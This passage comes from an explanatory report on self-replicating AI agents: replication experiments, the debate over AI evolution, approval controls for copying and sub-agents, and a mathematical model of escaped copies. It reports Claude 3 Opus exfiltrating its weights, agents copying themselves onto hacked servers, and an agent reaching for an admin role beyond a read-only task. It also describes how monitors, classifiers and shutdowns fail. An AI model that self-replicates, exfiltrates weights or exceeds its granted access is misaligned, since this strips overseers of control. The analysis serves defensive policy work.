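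Air and colleagues think the main difficulty would be finding servers that an agent can reach and break into and that have suitable processors, though they did not test this. Real servers also have defences that their targets lacked, such as systems that detect intruders. An agent would then have to keep its copy running after the machine's owner noticed the extra load.

The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, provides some indirect evidence that cheap devices could host AI systems. It has infected more than two million machines, mostly Android TV boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. But ordinary malware is tiny compared with a language model and does not need to run one to determine its next action.

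Copies could survive without evolving. Cadotte says that evidence of autonomous Darwinian evolution in a deployed population would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. In Anthropic's experiments, which are relevant to inheritance, researchers gave new instances of Qwen3.5-9B the notes of earlier ones. Digital Trends reports that the success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. According to 24 Chasa, it rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, so 84 per cent may not be typical.

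This is inheritance of acquired traits, since each instance could start with what its predecessors had worked out. It also suggests that copies could improve without any change to their weights. But the experimenters passed on the notes, and improvement from one generation to the next does not require selection. To demonstrate evolution, they would have had to let copies with different notes compete and find that some left more copies because of their notes.

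### Is the market already a form of natural selection?

Even if AI systems are not yet evolving in the wild, people can disagree about whether current development is leading there. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. For example, if customers preferred agents that need less supervision, companies would run more copies of those agents and build new ones like them, and a company that held back would lose business. Supervision would decline even if no company set out to reduce it.

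Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, responded in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that natural selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on which traits selection favours and who controls reproduction. Companies, customers and regulators all want AI to be helpful and obedient, which makes it similar to a domesticated animal. If anything, today's models are too agreeable.

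Both arguments can be partly right. Customers may want an agent that obeys them and also works for days without asking for approval. Selection for the second trait could reduce oversight even if every agent still obeyed its user.

Müller and colleagues object that developers aren't the only ones who select AI models. Once a model is in use, platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and attackers may favour versions that are good at attacking. This later selection could undo the original domestication. Boudry counts even the attackers as breeders, and adds that AI systems should be less likely to all converge on one selfish type if many people are selecting for different things.

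Selection by many people is not blind, but diversity is reassuring only if the danger comes from AI systems in general becoming selfish. A single lineage that spreads without permission could cause serious harm, and more independent breeders means more chances to produce one. Breeding can also produce traits that nobody chose. Breeding dogs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems, and selecting AI agents for persistence might likewise make them harder to stop.

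It is more useful to distinguish variants by who decides to copy them. If a person chooses to download and run a variant, human selection is still at work, even if the person chooses badly. Once a variant can get itself copied without anyone making that choice, it no longer has to appeal to people to spread. An approval rule for replication would guard against this, however one classifies the open-weight community.

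### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues fear that selecting AI for cognitive ability will erode human control. Boudry thinks an AI's desire to escape would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The replication experiments support each side on a different point. Models seem to become better at replicating as their general ability improves. Pan and colleagues found this correlation across models, and the replication success rate of successive versions of Claude Opus rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, though Anthropic was probably not trying to make them better at it. But AISI found no spontaneous attempts to replicate while capability rose, as Boudry would expect.

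Boudry's claim about where a drive to survive could come from is harder to defend. Claude 3 Opus began copying out its weights after further training on a set of documents, with no long history of blind selection and no instruction to value survival. Boudry would probably not count this as a real drive. He attributes apparent deception and malice in language models to their ability to continue a story, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. That explanation may well be right, but it is less reassuring when the model controls an agent, because the text it writes next may be a command that the computer carries out.

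A person can also supply the motive with a prompt, as Air and colleagues did and an attacker could. Boudry himself thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He doubts this would be catastrophic, since defenders would adapt too, as they have to computer viruses, and could use well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

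### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a test case

The dispute over the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the difference between breeding and an ecosystem scenario. The program keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues emphasise that the search is open-ended and improves the system's own ability to write code. Farm breeding has no equivalent, since improved livestock do not become better at designing their offspring.

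But that feature affects how new variants arise, whereas breeding concerns which variants reproduce. That depends largely on how agents perform on two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Cadotte notes that a weighting specified by the developers also affects which agents become parents. No agent can gain descendants by spreading to another computer.

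The machine therefore remains a breeding programme. It would move towards an ecosystem scenario if agents could raise their scores by altering the tests, or make copies outside the archive. Developers could check for both, so the example is more useful for identifying what needs protecting than for judging how close the danger is.

### What precaution adds

Müller and colleagues warned in their original paper of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas AI has only been domesticated. Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say he misread the comparison, which was about failing to close routes scientists already knew about. On that reading, the analogy supports acting early but is not evidence that evolvable AI is close.

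Their case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for controls on replication. Agents can already copy models onto easy targets, and newer models do it far more reliably than models from a year earlier. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal and supports Müller and colleagues' proposed measures against them. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon such agents might begin to evolve. The case for an approval rule does not depend on the answer, because a system that copies itself without permission is a problem even if every copy is identical.

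## How could copying and self-deployment be held to human approval?

A rule against unapproved copying has to work even if an agent ignores it. Operators can try to enforce the rule by controlling what a copy needs: the model's weights or access to a service that runs them, computing capacity, credentials, a network path and usually money. An agent that cannot get one of these will struggle to set up an independent copy, although one that hijacks other people's machines may not need money.

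### Controlling what a copy needs

Since agents can use a model through a service, the developer can keep the weight file on separate servers and give no agent permission to open it. A limit on outgoing data helps if that protection fails. At one byte per weight, a model with 744 billion weights, the size of GLM-5.2, takes up 744 gigabytes and would take about seven days to send over a connection capped at 10 megabits per second, which gives staff time to notice. A model with 9 billion weights would take two hours and a 100-megabyte adapter 80 seconds, so the cap protects large models much better than small ones, and it does almost nothing to protect a harness, which is mostly text. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights.

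For computing capacity, the main control is a launch service that the agent can't command. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks whether the agent has permission for a request, and carries out the operation itself. If a custodian handled launches, an agent could ask for another instance but would never hold the credentials needed to start one. The custodian could also enforce a quota. Gong and colleagues want limits on self-modification that the affected component cannot override, and quotas need the same protection because an agent that can edit its quota can raise it.

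Operators can also block network access. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent *Codex* has no network access by default and runs in a sandbox enforced by the computer's operating system.

Spending controls can tie a payment to one purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation covers the contents of a specific transaction. An agent authorised to buy a software licence could not use that authorisation to rent a server.

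### Identifiers and expiring credentials

A credential is data, such as a password or digital token, that shows a service what the holder may do. If 50 agents share one person's login, the service can't tell them apart. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads (running software) rather than as users. It also relays an industry group's recommendation that a registry list every workload's identity with an owner of record.

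*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes tokens that name both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. If each instance also had its own identifier, a log could show which of 50 agents deleted a file and on whose behalf. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which lets the agent act for a set period. Delegation can end early if the agent misbehaves.

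Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem. Revocation can take effect sooner, but someone has to find every permission the agent relies on. Suppose two teams have each authorised a shared testing agent and one withdraws its permission. Under VERA, a scheme covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the agent keeps its access through the other team. That makes sense for a shared tool, but anyone who wants to stop the agent altogether must revoke both permissions.

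A copy with its own weights and machine can keep running without valid credentials. It loses access only to services that check them.

Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked in a February concept paper how organisations identify and authorise agents. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and describes NIST's demonstration project as planned.

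### Customer checks by cloud providers

An agent that rents a server needs an account with a provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government have providers check who their customers are, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), it would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs.

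The department believed many providers already collected the required information. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, thought the department might be too optimistic about how easily providers could comply. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, still described the final rule as forthcoming in 2026.

Such checks would make it harder for an agent to open an account under a false name. They would not stop an agent that uses its operator's account, because the operator has already passed the check. The reporting requirement would probably miss such an agent too, since running one copy takes far less computing power than training a large model.

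### Shutdown drills

Rana and Singh propose shutdown tests, but operators also need to know whether a stop command reaches every copy. In a drill, they could start a known number of agents, let those agents start others, revoke all the credentials and count the agents still running.

Current software gives reasons to check whether stopping an agent also stops its descendants. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants, but *Nested sub-agents and authentication* warns that cancellation can be incomplete. When that happens, a reset reports a failure and the user has to look for the remaining tasks. Anthropic lists shutdown among the known limitations of agent teams, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which one session leads several others.

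Passing one drill would not be enough for systems that change. Eiben and colleagues compare controlling evolving robots to an arms race, in which people have to keep adjusting the controls.

| What the control covers | Control | Status in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage that agents cannot read; limits on outgoing data | Anthropic reports limiting outgoing data |
| Computing capacity | Separate launch service; quotas | Coding agents cap the number of sub-agents; a custodian for launches is a proposal here |
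| Credentials | Identifiers, expiry and revocation | Expiring tokens are common; standards for agents are still in development |
| Network path | Access off by default | Codex does this |
| Money | Authorisation tied to one purchase | Google has a protocol for this |
| Cloud account | Identity checks on customers | The Commerce Department believed many providers collected the information; its 2024 rule was a proposal |
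| Stopping every copy | Shutdown drills | Stop commands exist; Rana and Singh propose mandatory shutdown tests |

### A request for 50 workers

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to update 50 software packages, and the agent asks for 50 parallel workers. Under a strict version of these controls, the agent sends the launch service a request stating the task, the number of workers, the tools they need and how long they will run. The agent cannot approve this request itself. The engineer can approve it if it is within her approval limit, and otherwise it goes to her manager.

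The service then reserves 50 places in the team's quota before it starts anything. *Provable Authority* proposes this order for transactions in general, reserving capacity against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. Without the reservation, two agents could both see the last free place and both fill it.

Each worker receives its own identifier, instructions for one package, and a credential that lets it change only that package. It does not get the parent's cloud credentials. Its permission expires after an hour, or sooner if it finishes or the engineer stops the job.

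A worker might then request workers of its own. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it has and would let operators cap the length of a chain of delegation. These rules would limit what each new worker can do but not the number of workers, because one worker could pass the same narrow permission to a hundred others. Each request for a new worker must therefore go to the launch service and count against the same 50 places. If all 50 are in use, the worker must wait or the engineer must approve more places.

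Existing tools handle the request differently. The table shows the default settings described in OpenAI's *Subagents*, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenClaw's documentation. Users can change all of these defaults.

| | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on agents at once | 6 open threads | 20 running sub-agents per session | 5 active children per agent |
| Layers below the main agent | 1 | 3 | 5 |
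| Result for 50 workers | They take turns | They take turns | They take turns, or workers start others |
| What a worker inherits | Sandbox and approval settings | Permission settings and most tools | Tool policy, sandbox and shared credentials |

Codex gives each worker in a batch job 30 minutes by default, so 50 workers running six at a time could take up to four and a half hours. These workers cannot start other workers. Claude Code does not start a new sub-agent while 20 are running, but it does not limit the total over a session, and resumed sub-agents can push the number running above 20.

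OpenClaw has the smallest limit per agent but allows the most agents in total. If the main agent starts five others and each of those starts five more, down to the fifth layer, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active descendants, and no agent has exceeded its limit. To control the total, operators need one limit shared by the main agent and all its descendants.

One approval can also cover more than the user expects. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code needs permission, the user sees a prompt that names the sub-agent. Any answer that lasts beyond that one action applies to the whole session. In a session with 50 sub-agents, a lasting permission for one would therefore cover the other 49.

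### Scaling, sub-agents and self-deployment

In ordinary scaling, an operator writes a rule such as "start another instance when more than 100 requests are waiting, up to a maximum of 40". Software starts the instances, but the operator chose the model, the trigger and the maximum. An approved sub-agent differs because another agent may decide when to start it, within limits that a person has accepted. Prohibited self-deployment would include an agent renting a server and starting a copy of itself there without being asked, or setting up a scheduled task that restarts it after its operator has shut it down.

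Approved sub-agents are already becoming harder to distinguish from self-deployment. Codex used to start sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new "proactive" mode in which Codex may start them whenever it judges that they would help, subject to the same caps. A user who selects this mode has approved a general policy rather than each sub-agent. Claude Code delegates on its own judgement without a special mode, so a user who never looked at the settings has approved very little.

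Users also can't approve something they don't know about. According to claudefa.st, a blog about Claude Code, a 2026 release let sub-agents start other sub-agents while the official documentation still said they could not. The documentation now describes the feature.

Even ordinary scaling can give an agent influence over how many copies run. If an agent can send requests to the service that runs its model, it can create enough work to trigger another instance, up to the operator's maximum.

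A practical test is whether a person set limits that the new instance cannot exceed, and whether stopping the parent also stops the new instance. A sub-agent in Codex's proactive mode could pass, but a copy on a server that the operator doesn't know about would fail. The test does not cover changes that carry over to later instances. For example, Claude Code can give a sub-agent a memory directory that persists between conversations, so the sub-agent may stop on time but leave notes that influence its successors.

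### Approving each instance or approving a budget

Suppose a company starts 3,600 instances an hour. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the company would need 30 people reviewing without a break, and they might review poorly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6 per cent of these commands. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, someone who approves 50 workers one at a time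 might well be paying little attention by the last.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. This suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. It does not prove that they are better at finding dangers in plans, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

This favours approving a policy or budget, such as "up to 50 workers at once and 200 in total, in this code repository only, until 6 p.m." Human approval then means that a person set the limits, without necessarily reviewing each instance. The limits must cover the total as well as the number running at once, or short-lived workers could replace one another indefinitely. They should also specify what workers may pass on, or a budget meant for 200 similar workers could be used for successive workers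 that rewrite the instructions they inherit.

Software can check actions within the budget. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and it benefits commercially if its agents can work with fewer interruptions. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7 per cent of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

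A second program doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. Gong and colleagues warn that verifiers can share systematic blind spots. This seems particularly likely if the checker and the agent come from the same lineage.

The best arrangement is probably for software to approve routine workers within a budget and for a person to decide on requests for a new host, broader permissions or an instance that will outlive its parent. Those requests should be rare enough for the person to consider each one properly.

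### How the controls fail

Isolation can fail through a simple mistake, as in 2026 when a misunderstanding left Anthropic's supposedly offline test environment connected to the internet. It also takes work to maintain, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Users can avoid both this work and permission prompts by turning the checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

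Credentials that grant too much access can defeat several controls at once. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked it. An agent with that role might be able to start servers, create more credentials and charge the costs to its operator. OpenClaw has a milder version of the problem. It has no setting to isolate an agent from the credentials that all agents share, so assigning an agent a narrow task would not stop it from using them.

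Permission rules can also be broader than they look. Some Claude Code users allow any command that runs a Python program. This permits almost anything, since the agent can write the program itself.

Finally, many hosts fall outside these schemes. A launch service controls only the computers connected to it, and customer checks apply only at providers that carry them out. An agent on a hijacked device, or on the private computer of someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, needs approval from neither. Online services could still hinder such a copy by refusing agents that cannot prove their identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes Web Bot Auth, an emerging protocol that lets an agent do this cryptographically when it visits a website. But a site that also serves anonymous human visitors would still have to detect agents posing as humans.

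## How much leakage can replication controls tolerate?

These controls will probably let some unauthorised copies through, so they would not provide the complete control that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research demands. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that any control will select for ways round it "unless 100% efficient". Whether a regulator could accept incomplete control depends first on how many copies an escaped copy makes before someone removes it.

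### When a lineage dies out

Let m be the average number of successors that an unauthorised copy leaves before removal. If m is 0.8, 100 escaped copies leave about 80 successors, which leave about 64 more. The expected number after t generations is 100 × 0.8ᵗ, which is about 11 after ten generations and 0.1 after thirty. Any lineage whose m stays below 1 eventually dies out. If m is above 1, the lineage can grow indefinitely, although chance may still end it while it is small. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections and call the equivalent of m the reproduction number.

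The replication experiments measured how often an attempt succeeds. The average number of new copies each copy makes, m, also depends on how many attempts it makes before someone removes it. One Qwen model succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts against its second target. At that rate, m is 0.9 if each copy makes ten attempts and 1.8 if each makes twenty. Defenders can therefore lower m by making each attempt harder or by finding copies sooner.

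How far m is below 1 also matters, because one escape leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) copies over all generations, counting the first. That is 5 copies when m is 0.8, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99.

### A steady supply of escapes

Even if every unauthorised lineage is dying out, authorised agents may keep starting new ones. Suppose there are A authorised agents, and each has a probability e of producing an unauthorised copy in any generation. If U is the number of unauthorised copies, then

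Uₜ₊₁ = mUₜ + eA.

In each generation, the U existing escaped copies leave an average of m successors each, or mU in total, and another eA copies escape from the A agents still under control. If A is constant and m is below 1, the number of escaped copies settles at eA/(1 − m). With 30,000 agents and an e of 0.0001, three copies escape per generation, so the number settles at 15 if m is 0.8, or 60 if m is 0.95.

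If A grows by 10 per cent a generation, the number of unauthorised copies eventually grows at the same rate. If there are 15 unauthorised copies at the start and m is 0.8, then after 25 generations there would be about 325,000 authorised agents and 108 unauthorised copies, even though every unauthorised lineage would still be dying out. To prevent this growth, the operator would have to cut e by about 9 per cent each generation.

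Fifteen copies might be tolerable if all they do is waste computing time. If a single copy could cause a disaster, the relevant figure is the chance of any escape, which is about 95 per cent per generation in this example. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require an e of about one in three million, and the chance of at least one escape within 100 generations would still be 63 per cent. The demand for complete control makes most sense if regulators plan for the worst outcomes, as Müller and colleagues want.

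Cadotte, an independent researcher, analyses this kind of model in his November 2026 preprint and derives a budget for escapes. Escapes add at most Nεd to the expected harm, where N is the expected number of opportunities to escape, ε is the highest probability of escape at any of them, and d is the most harm that one escape can add. If 30,000 agents each have one opportunity per generation for 100 generations, ε is 0.0001, and each escape adds at most five hours of clean-up work, the expected clean-up work from escapes is at most 1,500 hours.

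The budget limits only the average number of unauthorised copies. If that average is 15, the developer can't rule out a 10 per cent chance of 150 or more without knowing more about how the number varies.

Cadotte also gives a limit on the total number of escapes over all future time, but one of its conditions is that the authorised population dies away. If a population of 30,000 agents shrank by 10 per cent a generation, with the same e, the expected total would be at most 30. The limit doesn't apply to a company that keeps 30,000 agents running, where three escapes a generation would add up to 300 after 100 generations and keep rising.

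The formula for U assumes that m and e stay fixed and that unauthorised copies do not affect one another. The values used here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real deployment.

### Selection for escape

If variants differ in how well they evade removal, the average m rises as the worse evaders disappear. Suppose 9,999 escaped copies have an m of 0.1 and one has an m of 1.5. The expected numbers of copies in each group are as follows:

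| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.3 | 102 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| 23 | 0 | 11,223 | 11,223 |

By the fourth generation the total has fallen by more than 99.9 per cent, but about five of the six remaining copies are resistant, and their descendants outnumber the original population by generation 23. Someone watching only the total at generation four would think the control was working. If each copy's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts, the resistant lineage has about a 42 per cent chance of dying out by luck.

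Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. *Recognition–decision–execution*, a paper on antimicrobial design, notes that even doses too low to stop bacteria growing can favour resistant variants. Bacteria often evolve resistance in predictable ways, such as pumping the drug out of the cell or altering the molecule it targets. An article from GARDP (2026), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, reports that resistance contributed to about 4.7 million deaths in 2021 and directly caused about 1.1 million of them.

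This supports the claim that imperfect control selects for escape, but imperfect control can still be useful. In the example, the control eliminated nearly 10,000 copies and did not create the resistant one. Doctors still use antibiotics despite resistance because the drugs cure many infections. Selection for escape does mean that a control will lose its effect if nobody adapts it.

A resistant variant must also appear before selection can favor it. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, a paper on engineered soil bacteria, explains that the chance of this depends on both the mutation rate and the population size. If a mutation in one gene can disable a bacterium's built-in kill switch, one will almost certainly occur in a population large enough to use in a field.

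By the same reasoning, regulators have grounds to keep the number of escaped AI copies low even if those copies do little harm. Suppose one in 10,000 new unauthorised copies acquires a heritable change that raises its m above 1. This would happen about once in 670 generations with a standing population of 15, and about once in 170 with a population of 60.

Only a heritable change would have this effect, so stopping escaped copies from passing on their notes would slow selection even if it did not reduce the number of copies.

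Engineered microbes provide some evidence that leakage can be harmless. According to *From domination to partnership*, a paper on using microbes to clean up pollution, about one cell in 100 billion escapes the best laboratory containment. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion cells, so about ten would still escape. Yet in the few large field releases, engineered bacteria declined rapidly or merged into the local microbial community, with no sign of runaway spread. This was probably because they competed poorly with wild bacteria, which amounts to a low m. Escaped AI copies might face no comparable competition.

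To rely on a low m, a regulator would need some assurance that m will not exceed 1 in later variants. Testing the deployed system and every version one change away from it is not enough. Cadotte gives an example in which the original copying rule and its only immediate modification never produce an unauthorised copy, but a second modification does so 5 per cent of the time in one state. He proposes defining a class of safe rules and proving that any permitted change to a rule in the class produces another rule in the class. The proof would cover only the changes included in the model, not a route that the developer had overlooked.

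### Lineages that grow only together

Measuring m for each lineage separately can also give the wrong answer. Cadotte imagines one lineage that supplies credentials and another that supplies computing capacity, so that each reproduces better when the other is common. In his model, the number by which a lineage multiplies in each generation is

0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x),

where x is the abundance of its partner. The unit of abundance is arbitrary and could represent 1,000 agents. A lineage without its partner has an m of 0.75, and after 15 generations only about 1 per cent of it is left. If both lineages start at one unit, however, their combined abundance rises from 2 to about 128 over the same period.

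Each of two partner lineages grows only when the other's abundance is above 0.5. If both start at 0.25 or less, each shrinks by at least 10 per cent a generation. A low level of leakage could therefore be safe and a higher one unsafe under the same controls.

Switching between controls can also cause growth. To put Cadotte's second example in terms of two platforms, suppose that under rule A, each agent on platform Y leaves two successors on platform X, while agents on X leave none. Under rule B, each agent on X leaves two successors on Y, while agents on Y leave none. Either rule alone eliminates the population within two generations, because all successors are on the platform where agents leave none. But if the operator alternates the rules, starting with A, ten agents on Y become 20 on X, then 40 on Y, then 80 on X.

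In matrix form, with platform X listed first, the rules are

A = (0 2; 0 0) and B = (0 0; 2 0),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Applying either rule twice gives zero, since A² = B² = 0. Applying A and then B gives BA = (0 0; 0 4), which multiplies the agents on Y by four every two generations.

Real controls would rarely block replication completely, but the result doesn't depend on the zeros. Cadotte replaces each zero with 0.1, so that agents on either platform can leave successors on both. Either rule alone then reduces the population by about 45 per cent a generation in the long run, while alternating them still roughly doubles it. Operators might create a similar pattern by accident if they patched one platform at a time and moved workloads to the other.

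Cadotte proves that the population in this modified example dies out if each rule stays in force for at least two generations before a switch. More generally, an operator could look for a weighted count of agents that falls by at least a fixed percentage under every rule, which would guarantee decline whatever order the rules were applied in. No such weighting exists for A and B, because rule A would reduce the count only if an agent on Y counted more than twice as much as one on X, and rule B would reduce it only if the opposite were true.

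Bad periods also matter more if they cluster. In another of Cadotte's examples, random conditions roughly double or halve a population in each generation, with equal probability. The population has a 50 per cent chance of tripling within two generations if the conditions persist, but no chance if good and bad generations strictly alternate. A regulator who knew only the probabilities for a single generation could not tell these cases apart, because those probabilities are the same in both. Monitoring failures in several consecutive generations would likewise be worse than the same number of isolated failures.

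These examples show what can happen under specified rules of reproduction, but not whether any AI lineages help one another in this way or how often real controls would combine so badly.

### The record of computer viruses

Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He sees computer viruses as the closest analogue. A new virus can spread for a time because defenders do not yet recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders update their protection long before the virus reaches every computer. They have never eradicated viruses, yet decades of this arms race have not led to a truly catastrophic outcome.

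The comparison is good evidence that incomplete control does not have to end in disaster. A successful new virus starts with an m above 1, and defenders bring it below 1 after they recognise the threat. Disease control is nearly always incomplete too. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

Defenders succeed in this way only if they respond within few enough generations. At an m of 1.5, one copy becomes about 58 after ten generations, 3,300 after twenty and 190,000 after thirty. Anthropic's researchers expected copies on cheap devices to take days to double. If copies double every three days and defenders take a month to respond, one copy becomes about 1,000, which defenders could probably deal with. Copies that doubled much faster would leave them less time.

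The comparison may also fail because new variants arise differently. Viruses that alter their own code mostly do so to disguise themselves, and human programmers have generally had to invent new methods of attack. The Toronto group's prototype worm used language models to devise a different attack for each target, so one update might block only some of its attacks. But the models need much more computing power than ordinary malware, which makes the copies easier to notice.

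An arms race can do great harm even if neither side wins. Boudry himself gives the example of antibiotic resistance, an arms race in which millions of people die each year. Computer viruses have done far less harm, but harm from AI would depend on what the copies could do after they spread.

Boudry's own exception is a rogue AI that improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that human hunters did drive several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI, not just with less intelligent opponents. This argument holds only if the well-behaved AI is at least roughly as capable as the feral AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the magazine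 version of his essay, includes the abstract of his paper with Friederich, which warns that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could pose "a grave danger to human societies". The history of computer viruses offers little reassurance about superintelligent AI, because no virus has been more intelligent than its opponents.

### What a regulator would have to measure

Regulators could set a tolerable level of leakage only if they had estimates of several quantities.

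| Quantity | What it determines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authorised agents, and its growth | How many opportunities for escape there are | Operators must count short-lived sub-agents as well as main agents |
| Probability of escape, e | How many new unauthorised lineages start | Rare events require very large tests |
| m for the variants that spread best | Whether any lineage can grow | An average can hide a rare resistant variant |
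| Length of a generation, compared with response time | How far a lineage can grow before defenders act | It depends on which computers the copies can reach |
| Rate of heritable changes that raise m | How soon a resistant variant is likely to appear | Testers must follow many generations |
| Harm done by each copy | How many copies are tolerable | It depends on what a copy can reach and do |

Operators are in the best position to measure the number of agents and e, but a low e is hard to demonstrate. If 30,000 independent trials produce no escapes, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that e is below 0.0001 under the conditions tested. Demonstrating an e below one in three million would take about nine million trials without an escape.

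Measuring m is harder, because investigators can study only the copies they find. Copies found quickly have had little time to leave successors, and the most successful copies may never be found, so estimates would tend to be too low. Experiments on closed networks can avoid this bias, because the testers know about every copy. These experiments would also need to test lineages together and switch between controls, for the reasons Cadotte gives, and to use defences similar to those on real computers.

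Some of these quantities may stay uncertain for a long time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. It concludes that several of its main parameters, including systematic risks and the accuracy of targeting, "remain difficult to estimate".

If regulators adopt release thresholds, as Rana and Singh propose, a threshold for the escape rate e alone would not be enough, because the same rate led to 15 standing copies in one example and 60 in another. A regulator without a reliable estimate of m could still limit the number of authorised agents and require operators to report each escape, including how long the copy ran and how many successors it left.

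## Do traits pass from a model to the models made from it?

Limits on copying work the same way whatever the copies contain, but ancestry records and reviews of modifications are worthwhile only if safety-relevant traits pass from a model to its descendants. Otherwise, knowing a model's parents would not help anyone judge its safety. If every trait passed on reliably, developers could test a base model once and trust everything made from it. The experiments suggest that traits pass on only some of the time, and the pattern depends on how the descendant is made.

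### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models account for about a fifth of model downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Most developers who fine-tune a model don't want to weaken its safeguards, but training on harmless data can weaken them anyway.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a test on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on one pass through Dolly, a general collection of questions and answers, then gave it harmful requests without trying to trick it. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers scored 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, all well above their levels before training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems also weakened two models' safeguards, though less than training on harmful examples did.

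How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two harmless datasets. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. The models fulfilled more of these requests after fine-tuning in every case, but in one setting the share ranged from 73 to 82 per cent depending only on the seed.

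The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions without that training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions in general, rather than from the loss of a safeguard.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and it became only slightly more harmful. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content rather than from the training process itself. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that guardrails were easier to break if the parent's safety training had used data similar to the later training data. Attackers' success rates differed by up to 10 per cent.

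A model fine-tuned on harmless data seems to keep its parent's ability to recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama3-8B before and after such training. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable inside the model, but it had become more inclined to comply with the harmful ones.

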